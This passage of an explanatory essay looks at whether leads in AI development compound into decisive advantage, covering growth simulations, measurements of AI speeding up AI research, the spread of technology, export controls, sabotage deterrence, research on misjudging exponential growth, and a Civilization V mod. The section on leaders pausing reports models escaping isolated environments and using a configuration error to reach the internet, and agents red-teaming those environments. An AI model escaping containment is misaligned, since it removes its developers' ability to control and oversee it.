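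Even when hardware is scarce, the leader can widen its lead by investing its extra income in chips and data centres. If investment adjusts quickly, the gap widens when βμ is greater than a(c + μ). For example, if a and c are both −0.2 and β is 0.5, the gap closes when μ is 0.05 and widens when μ is 0.06. In Sytsma's calibration, these values of μ correspond roughly to spending 5% and 6% of national income on AI infrastructure. Just above the threshold, however, the gap widens very slowly. With μ at 0.06, the logarithm of the gap would take about 120 years to double.

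### What the simulations found

Sytsma used the model to simulate 20 years under each of 4,000 combinations of parameters. He focused on runs in which the gap was still widening and the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. If they started with equal incomes, the leader's income would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to get that far ahead in 20 years.

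| Head start | Investment adjusts | Gap closes | Gap widens, but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slowly | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 3 months | Quickly | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |
| 24 months | Quickly | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

The head start had little effect on whether the gap eventually closed, but a longer one gave the leader more to build on. In the runs where the gap widened without reaching 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

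The 100-fold gap was reached in 2,024 runs. In 1,942 of them (96%), *a* was positive. Another 80 reached it through investment in hardware and two through the development flywheel. The flywheel is rarely the sole cause because growing use of AI soon runs into a shortage of hardware, after which investment matters more.

In a blog summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that runs with self-improving AI took a median of about 10 years to reach the 100-fold gap, and the fastest took about three. Without self-improvement, the median was about 14.5 years.

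These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the uncertain parameters, so they are not probabilities. He drew values at random from each range, treating them all as equally likely. The range for *a* was −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62.5% of the draws were positive. Within his ranges, a positive value of *a* widens the gap whatever the other parameters are. Much of the headline result therefore follows from the endpoints he chose for *a*.

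Sytsma calculated the upper end roughly, assuming that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the extra speed would remain as a lead after rivals had copied the rest. If only a tenth remained, the upper end would be about 0.2 and only about 41% of the draws would be positive. He had no historical data for β and ρ and let both range from 0 to 1.

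Sytsma says the model is not a forecast. It assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task, and its parameters stay fixed for 20 years. He notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap grew, the gap would become very large but stop growing. The simulations do show that a lead can compound without self-improving AI, even while rivals are copying the leader, though this usually takes longer.

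### Acting early and acting late

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could stop the leader. He took the runs that had reached the 100-fold gap and restarted them from when the leader was five times as rich. Under one policy, full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its research and construction. Under the other, ecosystem containment, it limits the use of the leader's AI in other countries.

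| Share of runs in which the gap no longer reached 100-fold by year 20 | With self-improving AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well against a leader that depends on building hardware, because it weakens several parts of that loop. It does little against self-improving AI, where even the strong version lowers a by only 0.06, so an a of 0.30 becomes 0.24 and the gap keeps widening. This is partly due to the size of the policies Sytsma chose. A follower that stole the leader's research might lower a by much more. Denial also requires the follower to control something that a much richer leader can't easily replace.

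Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. In the runs with self-improving AI, strong denial succeeded about 25% of the time if it began early enough, compared with 11.5% if it began at a fivefold gap. The other runs support his conclusion less clearly, because strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and tripling the policy's strength at a fivefold gap raised its success rate from 30% to 93%.

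### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In his August 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson asked whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing faster, without attacking anyone. National economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. Davidson thinks this could change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do mental and physical work. A country could then use its output to build more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output. Growth would become superexponential, and a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one.

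Davidson uses the growth law with p = 2, so an economy's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and an initial growth rate of 10% a year. The rest of the world then starts out growing at 6.7%. The larger bloc has 67% of world output after five years, 86% after nine and 99% just before the tenth. By then it is growing far faster than any economy in history. Davidson estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to produce almost all of the world's output, and he thinks doubling times of weeks may eventually be possible. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

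One of the argument's several conditions is that the leader must first produce more than half of world output. Countries that trade with one another grow as one economy, so the United States, with about 25% of world output, couldn't outgrow a bloc containing the other 75%. Davidson considers passing half plausible for the United States because Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. (If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, or 73% of the total. The share itself can't grow eightfold from 25%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

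The leader would also have to manage without trading with the rest of the world, or be able to threaten to stop. No country can make advanced chips alone, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch firm ASML knows about the machines that make them. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that began with more than half of world output would keep that share, and if its economy was doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. It might not have to stop trading, because the threat could win it terms that protected its lead.

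Davidson finds the copying of technology the most convincing objection. He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

Davidson also considers whether a dominant bloc would hold together. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth trade only with one another, they can outgrow the other 49. But 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25, and the 51 might foresee this and prefer not to start. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could keep a bloc together, and that a single country has a government to stop part of its economy from breaking away. The second reply is stronger, since allies with the same ideology have often competed over trade.

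Space could be another source of growth. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the solar system's resources would have an overwhelming economic advantage. Expanding into space might only make an existing lead permanent, but it would widen the lead if a country with, say, 60% of world output could claim more than 90% of the resources. Davidson thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the rest of the world, but still finds the idea "strikingly plausible".

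### How strong is the research loop now?

AI companies have reported several signs that the research loop is getting stronger. In September 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) covered the company's estimate that its Claude models now lead 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a task that Claude leads may be one that a person would have finished quickly.

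According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. The increase suggests that OpenAI finds the models useful, but it measures how much computing power they use, and the company's research may have sped up by far less.

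Surveys come closer to measuring the effect. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, made them about four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People can misjudge such gains badly. An experiment in early 2025 found that AI slowed software developers down, even though they believed it had sped them up.

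Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure to test whether the research loop could sustain itself. Both research effort and algorithmic efficiency have roughly tripled each year, so each 1% gain in efficiency has required about 1% more effort. The loop can sustain itself only if a 1% gain in efficiency improves AI enough to supply more than 1% extra research effort.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI ability by combining results from many tests. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score, so for an AI lead to feed on itself, each full point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, 4.8.

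Between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If AI went from providing no help to quadrupling productivity over that period, each point added about 9%. This is well short of 15%, and the fourfold estimate is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

The 9% is an average over the whole period, and the latest points may have added much more. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold.

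The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the observed 9% would exceed it. If efficiency triples but effort now grows ninefold a year because companies run so many AI researchers, the threshold rises to about 31%. Their conclusion is a reasonable best guess, but changing one input within the published range can reverse it.

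### Anthropic's pace in late 2026

In November 2026 METR published an outside estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Its researchers worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, examining its computing power and test results for unreleased models and interviewing staff. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, they found that progress on Anthropic's own index of test results had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall range was 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

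METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it considered this figure very uncertain. Growth in computing power didn't explain the change. The researchers mostly used the models as assistants and still did much of the work themselves. In informal polls, some employees said the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but the measured speed-up was far smaller, which is another reason to be careful with surveys.

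The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models improved overall. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Outsiders can't examine these questions properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The two analyses also aren't fully independent, since the September paper's lead author, Cunningham, works at METR.

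Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions partly by arguing that explaining the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

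A doubled pace is strong evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but it doesn't contradict the September calculation. If AI makes researchers twice as productive and then stops getting more useful to them, progress speeds up once and later slows as the problems get harder. A self-sustaining loop would keep raising the pace even if Anthropic stopped adding staff and chips. METR thinks the pace could rise further, but Anthropic is still adding both, so nobody has seen what would happen if it stopped.

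Whether the speed-up also widens Anthropic's lead depends on how its rivals speed up. If they can use the same AI tools and speed up at the same time, Anthropic's time lead shrinks, as in Kokotajlo's review of his own argument. If each company speeds up only when its own models become good enough, the time lead stays the same but covers more progress.

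## What holds an AI leader back?

Rivals usually soon acquire an AI developer's discoveries by reading its papers, hiring its staff, training on its models' outputs and sometimes stealing from it. This spread of technology, known as diffusion, is the main reason AI leads shrink today. Rival governments could also act against a leader, and leaders sometimes slow themselves down.

### How long AI leads last

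Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, identified the language model that scored highest on its Capabilities Index on each day from March 2023 to June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days. Seventeen models have led since, for a median of about seven weeks each.

| Longest leads | Developer | Took the lead | Days on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 |
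| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 2025 | 58 |

A company can lead for longer than any of its models. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI led from 10 June 2025 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, a little over five months. In that time its leading model was first o3-pro, then GPT-5 and then GPT-5 Pro.

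Some changes at the top may also be noise, because Epoch counts any model with a higher score as the new leader. In June 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro led with 161.3 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 161.0, but the uncertainty range for each score was more than ten points wide. The count also starts when a model is released, so it misses any time when only the developer had access to it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI measured their lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 by finding the last date on which no model was clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model had to outscore the older model it was compared with. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the gap may have widened slightly. These figures may be too low, because open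 models tend to do worse on tests that aren't public and the leading companies don't release all of their best models.

How far behind a model appears can depend heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. The model was about as capable as two-month-old American models on the tests DeepSeek had reported, but closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old, on CAISI's own tests. It scored 90% on a well-known set of science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%, but only 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language. CAISI isn't a neutral party, but its figure is more credible than DeepSeek's because it committed to its tests in advance. It estimates that the best American models generally lead the best Chinese ones by about eight months.

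A lead can also be larger in some skills than in others. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the newest American models on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But general benchmarks don't test Amodei's claim about cyber capabilities, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the latest frontier models at cyber tasks.

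An average also doesn't show how the gap changes over time. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI and computer chips, describes a cycle in which one developer jumps ahead with an advance, then others work out the method and catch up. An average lag of four months may therefore include periods when the leader is much further ahead. Whether the leader can gain a decisive strategic advantage depends largely on whether it could do something irreversible during one of those periods.

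### How rivals catch up

A published method saves rivals the work of inventing it. Even learning that something works helps them, because they then know the effort is worth making. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it included a graph of how performance rose with the computing power used for each answer. Davidson thinks the announcement made similar systems much easier to build. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), several developers followed with similar models within months. Epoch's rough guess is that one of these, DeepSeek-R1, took about a tenth as much computing power to train as o1.

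The follower still has to do part of the work, as with the technology discount in *Civilization IV*. A rival that learned all of a model's secrets on the day of its release might need another three months to train its own, and the leader would keep advancing during that time.

Copying also helps leaders. They read other developers' papers and can study open models as easily as anyone else. If a new technique doubles everyone's efficiency, a company with ten times its rival's computing power keeps that advantage. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

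Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, but they don't move only from leaders to followers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after allowing for lower prices in China, so staff movement may help the leaders as much as it helps anyone else.

Distillation is more useful to followers. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. The results below are for models trained this way on answers from DeepSeek-R1. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the table shows how many each model uses at any one time.

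| | Parameters in use | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier problems) | GPQA (advanced science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model achieved most of R1's score on the easier mathematics test but only about a third of R1's score on the competition problems. Someone who looked only at the easier test would greatly overestimate how much the model had learned.

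Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing power needed for a broad range of tasks severalfold, but probably not tenfold. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power and distillation makes that power three times as effective, the leader's advantage shrinks from tenfold to about 3.3-fold. Getting enough data isn't a serious obstacle. About 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models.

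The further behind a developer is, the more it can learn from a stronger model. Distillation is therefore negative feedback, like a catch-up mechanic that gives less help as the gap closes. A leader can weaken this feedback by keeping its best models private. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

Theft could close more of the gap at once. Someone who stole a model's parameters would have the model itself instead of an imitation, but would still need chips to run it and train a successor. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson says spies and hackers are hard to stop. He also thinks it is unrealistic to keep every copy of a new chip or robot away from foreign engineers, who could take it apart.

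### Davidson and Kokotajlo on the speed of copying

All this evidence comes from a period when people did most of the research. Davidson argues that one country could outgrow the world, but he finds diffusion a fairly convincing objection. Kokotajlo used the point about human research in his reply, arguing that people copy at human speed, while a leader whose AI systems do the research may progress much faster.

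Davidson expects diffusion mainly because of trade. Suppose an American company has AI that can do any mental work. To build things, the company also needs workers, factories and raw materials, and most of these are in other countries. It might sell its services to a German manufacturer, whose staff would follow the AI's instructions and build robots in their existing factory. Germany would then have the robots and the experience of making them. The American government could ban such sales, but a ban would greatly reduce American companies' revenue and might send their customers to Chinese competitors.

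Kokotajlo thought a fast leader wouldn't give the others time to benefit. He imagined a country with a six-month lead when AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly. Davidson estimated that in a scenario like AI 2027, such a lead might be worth 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more intelligently. Davidson agreed that rivals with weaker AI might then be too slow at copying. But he expected the burst of software progress to run out eventually, after which the rivals would have AI about as good as the leader's. If the robot economy still took years to build, they could catch up in that time.

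Kokotajlo expected the software and the robot economy to develop together. By the time rivals had equally good AI, the leader might own more than half of the machinery that mattered for further growth, and it could stop trading with them. He suggested that even a country as small as Israel might do this with a six-month lead if there was no war or embargo. But he conceded that the United States would probably catch up quickly if it had more than ten times as much computing power.

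They also disagreed about companies that the leader can't easily replace, such as the chip-machine maker ASML. Davidson thought ASML could demand a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and deal with the second-placed developer instead. Kokotajlo answered that the leader could buy ASML, bribe its employees or go directly to its suppliers. Davidson replied that much of what ASML knows is in people's heads or on computers with no internet connection, and that starting again with its suppliers would take many months. He thought Kokotajlo's strongest argument was that a leader might sabotage every other project for years, leaving ASML no other developer to deal with.

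Kokotajlo is right that past catch-up times are a poor guide to a world in which AI does the research. But the followers would have AI too, and even a system six months behind the best could help them copy. The leader would get away only if AI sped up the leader's research more than its rivals' copying, and nobody has measured either speed.

### Could export controls secure a longer lead?

A government can also try to stop diffusion. The United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Anthropic claimed in its policy paper *2028* (2026) that the United States and its allies might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, but only if they stopped Chinese developers from getting around the chip restrictions and from distilling American models.

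Chinese developers still get access to restricted chips. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The export rules don't prevent this, because they cover the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to change the rules, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

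Anthropic argues that a lead in chips compounds, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. It cites an analysis in which the Chinese firm Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

The company has a commercial interest in these policies, because it sells models that compete with Chinese ones and says Chinese developers copy its work. It also doesn't show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months. To reach that from CAISI's estimate of eight months, the lead would have to grow by 50% to 200%. Epoch's analysis supports the weaker claim that the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. Beyond that, Epoch is much less certain, because China may learn to make enough advanced chips itself. Anthropic sees little evidence that this will happen soon.

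Export controls do the opposite of a catch-up mechanic, because the leader uses its current advantage to weaken one of the forces that would otherwise help the followers.

### Alliances, sabotage and early attacks

In a strategy game, the other players often unite against the leader. Governments might instead side with the country that leads in AI. Anthropic expects a commanding American lead to attract partners, whose purchases and support would strengthen the lead. A country whose hospitals and factories depended on American AI would have a good reason to stay friendly with the United States. Unlike a conqueror in *Europa Universalis IV*, an AI leader might get ahead through trade that its neighbours welcome.

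If they did unite, they could withhold something the leader needs, such as ASML's machines. In Sytsma's simulations, strong denial usually stopped a leader that depended on building hardware, but it rarely stopped one with self-improving AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) describes a more drastic response. If one state seemed about to gain control of the world through AI, its rivals could sabotage its projects. They might begin with cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Because every state would expect this response, none would try to take control. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

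A rival that wants to stop the leader has to act before the lead becomes decisive. Suppose it values its present position at 100 and domination by the leader at 0, and expects to lose 15 to retaliation (these numbers are invented). An attack that is certain to work is worthwhile if the chance of domination exceeds 15%. If the attack has only a 50% chance of working, the threshold rises to 30%. In either case, the rival might attack a leader that would probably never have dominated anyone.

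In practice, the rival would struggle to estimate any of these numbers. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show whether the people inside have found a better algorithm. A government might miss a real breakthrough or attack because of a false rumour.

The effect of an attack may also be short-lived. Bombs can destroy chips, but the researchers would still know their methods and could keep copies of the model elsewhere. A leader whose advantage was growing fast could soon restore it. The leader may also doubt the threat, since bombing a nuclear-armed country could start a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that governments agree on how a confrontation would escalate and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would put fewer people at risk. This would make the threat easier to carry out, and so more believable.

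Deterrence also gives the leader a reason to hide its progress. Players of *Total War: Shogun 2* know roughly how far they can go before Realm Divide turns the other clans against them. In a real AI race, the leader would have to guess what its rivals would tolerate, and the rivals would have to guess how close the leader was. The threat of sabotage is most credible when a lead depends on accumulating chips slowly and visibly, since rivals might not have time to sabotage a leader that makes a sudden software breakthrough.

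### When leaders stop themselves

Leaders can also hold themselves back. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated environment. OpenAI said it had stopped for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release.

OpenAI paused training again in September because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many web programs use. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over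 security concerns* reported that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

If each developer's progress depends only on its own work, an 11-day pause shortens the leader's lead by 11 days. That is more than a fifth of the seven weeks a typical model stays on top, but only about a twentieth of the eight-month American lead over China. Together, the two pauses come to 25 days, about half of the seven weeks and a tenth of the eight months. OpenAI could therefore lose first place among American companies without much change in the American lead over China. Its lead probably shrank by less than 25 days, because it could still plan experiments, install chips and sell its existing models.

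A safety problem triggers a pause like this, whatever the size of the lead, so the pause isn't a catch-up mechanic. It is more like city upkeep in *Civilization IV*, which a large empire pays whether or not it is winning. More capable AI agents are better at escaping, so the developer with the best models tends to face this problem first.

The leader's followers may meet the same problem when their models become equally capable. If they also stop for 11 days, the leader regains its old time lead. It loses ground permanently only if the followers carry on regardless or benefit from its repairs. They have already benefited to some extent, since Brotli's developers have released a corrected version that anyone can install. Chinese developers may be less cautious, and so more likely to carry on. Anthropic says that only 3 of the top 13 had published any safety test results as of 2025, but a company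 can test its models without publishing the results.

Unlike pausing training, holding back a finished model can protect the leader's lead. The developer loses sales, but rivals can't distil a model they have no access to, and this can slow the spread of the leader's abilities.

Anthropic also argues that a close race discourages precautions, and that a larger American lead over China would make them easier to take. But a developer deciding whether to pause also has to consider its nearest competitor. If that is another American company a few weeks behind, an eight-month lead over China does little to keep the developer from being overtaken during a long pause.

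## Does playing these games teach anything about AI races?

Anyone who has finished a long game of *Civilization* has probably watched a small lead become an unbeatable one. This experience helps players think about AI only if they learn to recognise compound growth, can apply the lesson outside the game, and judge AI more accurately as a result. Psychologists and management researchers have tested how well people understand growth and feedback. Other researchers have built games that represent an AI race, but the outcomes depend heavily on the rules.

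### Underestimating compound growth

Without help, most people are bad at predicting compound growth. In 1975, psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people several years of figures for a rising pollution index and asked them to estimate its value in 1979. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants gave estimates below half the correct value, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

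A follow-up paper, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describes the error with a formula. If a series grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as if the factor were α·e^(βb), where α is 1 or slightly more and β is usually below 0.2. With b = 1, for example, the series runs 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 and reaches about 22,000 five steps later. Someone with α = 1 and β = 0.2 expects growth of 22% a step instead of 172%, and predicts about 400. Showing people more of the series doesn't improve their predictions.

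*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people make much smaller errors with decreasing series than with increasing ones, although only about a quarter of those who saw decreasing series as numbers reached the statistically correct standard. This suggests that showing players 1 divided by their holdings could make some kinds of growth easier to follow. Under the p = 2 growth law, for example, that number falls by the same amount every turn.

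*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* tested people on growth that affected their own lives. In March 2020, Lammers and colleagues asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. On average, participants underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, because they imagined nearly the same increase every day.

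People can know about exponential growth and still underestimate it. *Intuition and exponential growth* found this bias in 227 students in March 2020, although they were well educated and aware of it. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people each used 20 graphs to predict how an epidemic would continue. They underestimated its growth most when the epidemic was already advanced and the graph had a linear scale, on which equal distances represent equal numbers of cases.

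People also underestimate the benefit of slowing growth. Someone who expects 1,000 cases if a disease spreads fast and 200 if it spreads slowly should say that slowing it would prevent 800. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* compared such answers among people who had to estimate the benefit before making the two forecasts. Of those who saw the growth rate, 66% gave a smaller benefit than their own forecasts implied, as did 76% of those who saw the doubling time. If people make the same error about competitors, they will undervalue early attempts to slow a leader down.

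Someone who understands growth can still misjudge a lead, because recognising snowballing also requires noticing whether being ahead makes the leader grow faster than its rivals.

### Does practice help?

A 4X player gets far more practice with growth than someone answering a few questions in an experiment, and sees the effects of each decision over hundreds of turns. But experiments by the management researcher John Sterman suggest that this practice may not be enough.

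In Sterman's *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (1989), people managed the part of an economy that makes capital goods, such as machines and factories. They tried to match production to demand by ordering new capacity, which arrived after a delay, while old capacity wore out. This was difficult because the sector uses machines too, so expanding it adds to the orders it has to fill. A manager who responds to rising orders by expanding will see orders rise further, and may expand again before the first new factory opens. When enough factories have opened, the manager stops ordering, demand falls, and some of the new capacity stands idle.

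In *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, Paich and Sterman (1992) write that earlier experiments pointed to a common cause of such mistakes: people don't allow enough for feedback, delays and nonlinear effects. To test whether people could learn to do better, they had participants launch a new product in a simulated market. Satisfied customers told others about the product, and production became cheaper with experience, so sales could grow quickly. But a firm that kept expanding could end up with far too much capacity once most potential customers had bought the product.

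Paich and Sterman varied the strength of the game's feedback loops and let people play repeatedly. Average results improved with practice, but practice didn't reduce the harm done by strong feedback. The participants got better at the game without gaining much insight into the loops that drove it. A *Civilization* player could similarly learn that founding a second city early wins games, without being able to tell when early expansion would be a mistake.

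Direct teaching seems more promising. Lammers and colleagues reduced people's errors by taking them through the arithmetic in smaller steps. *Is my visualization better than yours?* reports that a short lesson reduced mistakes in reading graphs of exponential growth. These tasks were much simpler than running a company, so the results don't prove that teaching works better than experience. But they suggest that players would learn more from a game if somebody explained its feedback loops.

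In the graph experiment, people who used an ordinary scale answered the first three questions, which were about describing the graph, with about 90% accuracy. But about 40% chose the wrong answer when they had to compare the curves and predict future growth. A logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal percentage increases, helped with predictions but made the graph harder to describe. Someone might therefore read the size of an AI lead correctly from a chart and still misjudge how it will change.

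Players may also be poor judges of what they have learned. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) let people pay for help with the arithmetic in growth problems. How much people were willing to pay was only weakly related to how much the help would have improved their answers, so they didn't understand where their errors came from. A player's belief that *Civilization* taught them about compounding is therefore weak evidence that it did.

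### Taking a lesson out of the game

None of these experiments compared strategy players with other people or included questions about AI. Researchers could test directly whether playing helps people understand compounding by randomly assigning them to a game in which leads compound or one in which they don't, then asking everyone to predict growth in an unfamiliar setting. Random assignment would matter because people who already understand compounding may be more likely to enjoy 4X games. To test judgement about AI, researchers could add questions whose answers can be checked later, such as how many months behind the leader the best open-weight model will be in a year.

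The coronavirus experiments come closest to showing that understanding growth better can change political opinions. Participants who got help with the arithmetic supported social distancing more than those who didn't. But the lesson and the political question were about the same virus, and the participants knew how fast it was spreading. Someone applying a lesson from *Civilization* to AI first has to decide whether the two grow in a similar way.

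People do draw lessons from these games. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk lists "life lessons" from *Polytopia*, a short 4X game that Musk plays on his phone, including making the most of every turn and that empathy is not an asset. The list records what Musk and the people around him took from the game, but it isn't evidence that the lessons are true or that they helped him in business. He may like the game because it suits habits he already had as a manager.

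A lesson that is right in one setting can also be harmful in another. Fast expansion is usually good play in a 4X game because each new city produces resources that help build the next. In Paich and Sterman's market, it can bankrupt the company because demand for the product eventually falls. A company buying AI chips could be in either position, and a player who has experienced only one kind of game may be too sure which it is.

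### A *Civilization* game about superintelligence

In January 2018, the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to human survival, released a mod (an addition that changes a game's rules) for *Civilization V*. According to CSER, Shai Shapira developed the mod and Shahar Avin, a CSER researcher, managed the project. Avin wanted players to experience the tensions and hard choices on the way to superintelligent AI, and he thought games were "an excellent way to deliver a complex message to a wide audience". According to the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory that lists a talk by Avin, the mod was meant to make both the risks and possible solutions accessible.

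Rock Paper Shotgun's *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod* describes the rules. The mod replaces the usual scientific victory, launching a spaceship, with a race to collect enough AI research points from special buildings. Every research centre, whoever owns it, also adds to a shared risk counter. If the counter reaches 800, a superintelligence escapes human control and everybody loses. Players can build safety centres to slow the counter, but the technology for them arrives long after AI research begins to be available. They can also develop military AI, which strengthens their armies and raises the risk.

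The shared counter gives each player a reason to take too much risk. In an invented example, Anna and Ben have five research centres each, and every centre adds equally to research and risk. If Anna builds a sixth, her research speeds up by 20% but the counter speeds up by only 10%, and Ben shares the extra danger. A player who is certain to lose has even less reason for caution, because second place and human extinction both count as defeats in the game.

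War makes cooperation harder still. In an interview with The Verge, quoted by Kotaku Australia, Avin described being stuck between two aggressive civilisations. Wars like these use up a player's resources, which makes the risk from AI very difficult to manage, and Avin said this had surprised him.

The reviewer for Rock Paper Shotgun never felt the pressure that Avin wanted players to feel. The reviewer had snowballed earlier in the game and was so far ahead in technology by the time AI research began that there was no race. Military AI held no attraction, and there was no hurry to build research centres before safety centres became available. The reviewer attributed much of this to the difficulty setting, which was a little too easy, while the next one up was far too hard.

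According to PC Gamer's *University of Cambridge launches Civ 5 superintelligence mod*, the creators suggested starting a game in the modern era because the mod affects only the late game. A later start would also give players less time to build a lead, making a close race more likely.

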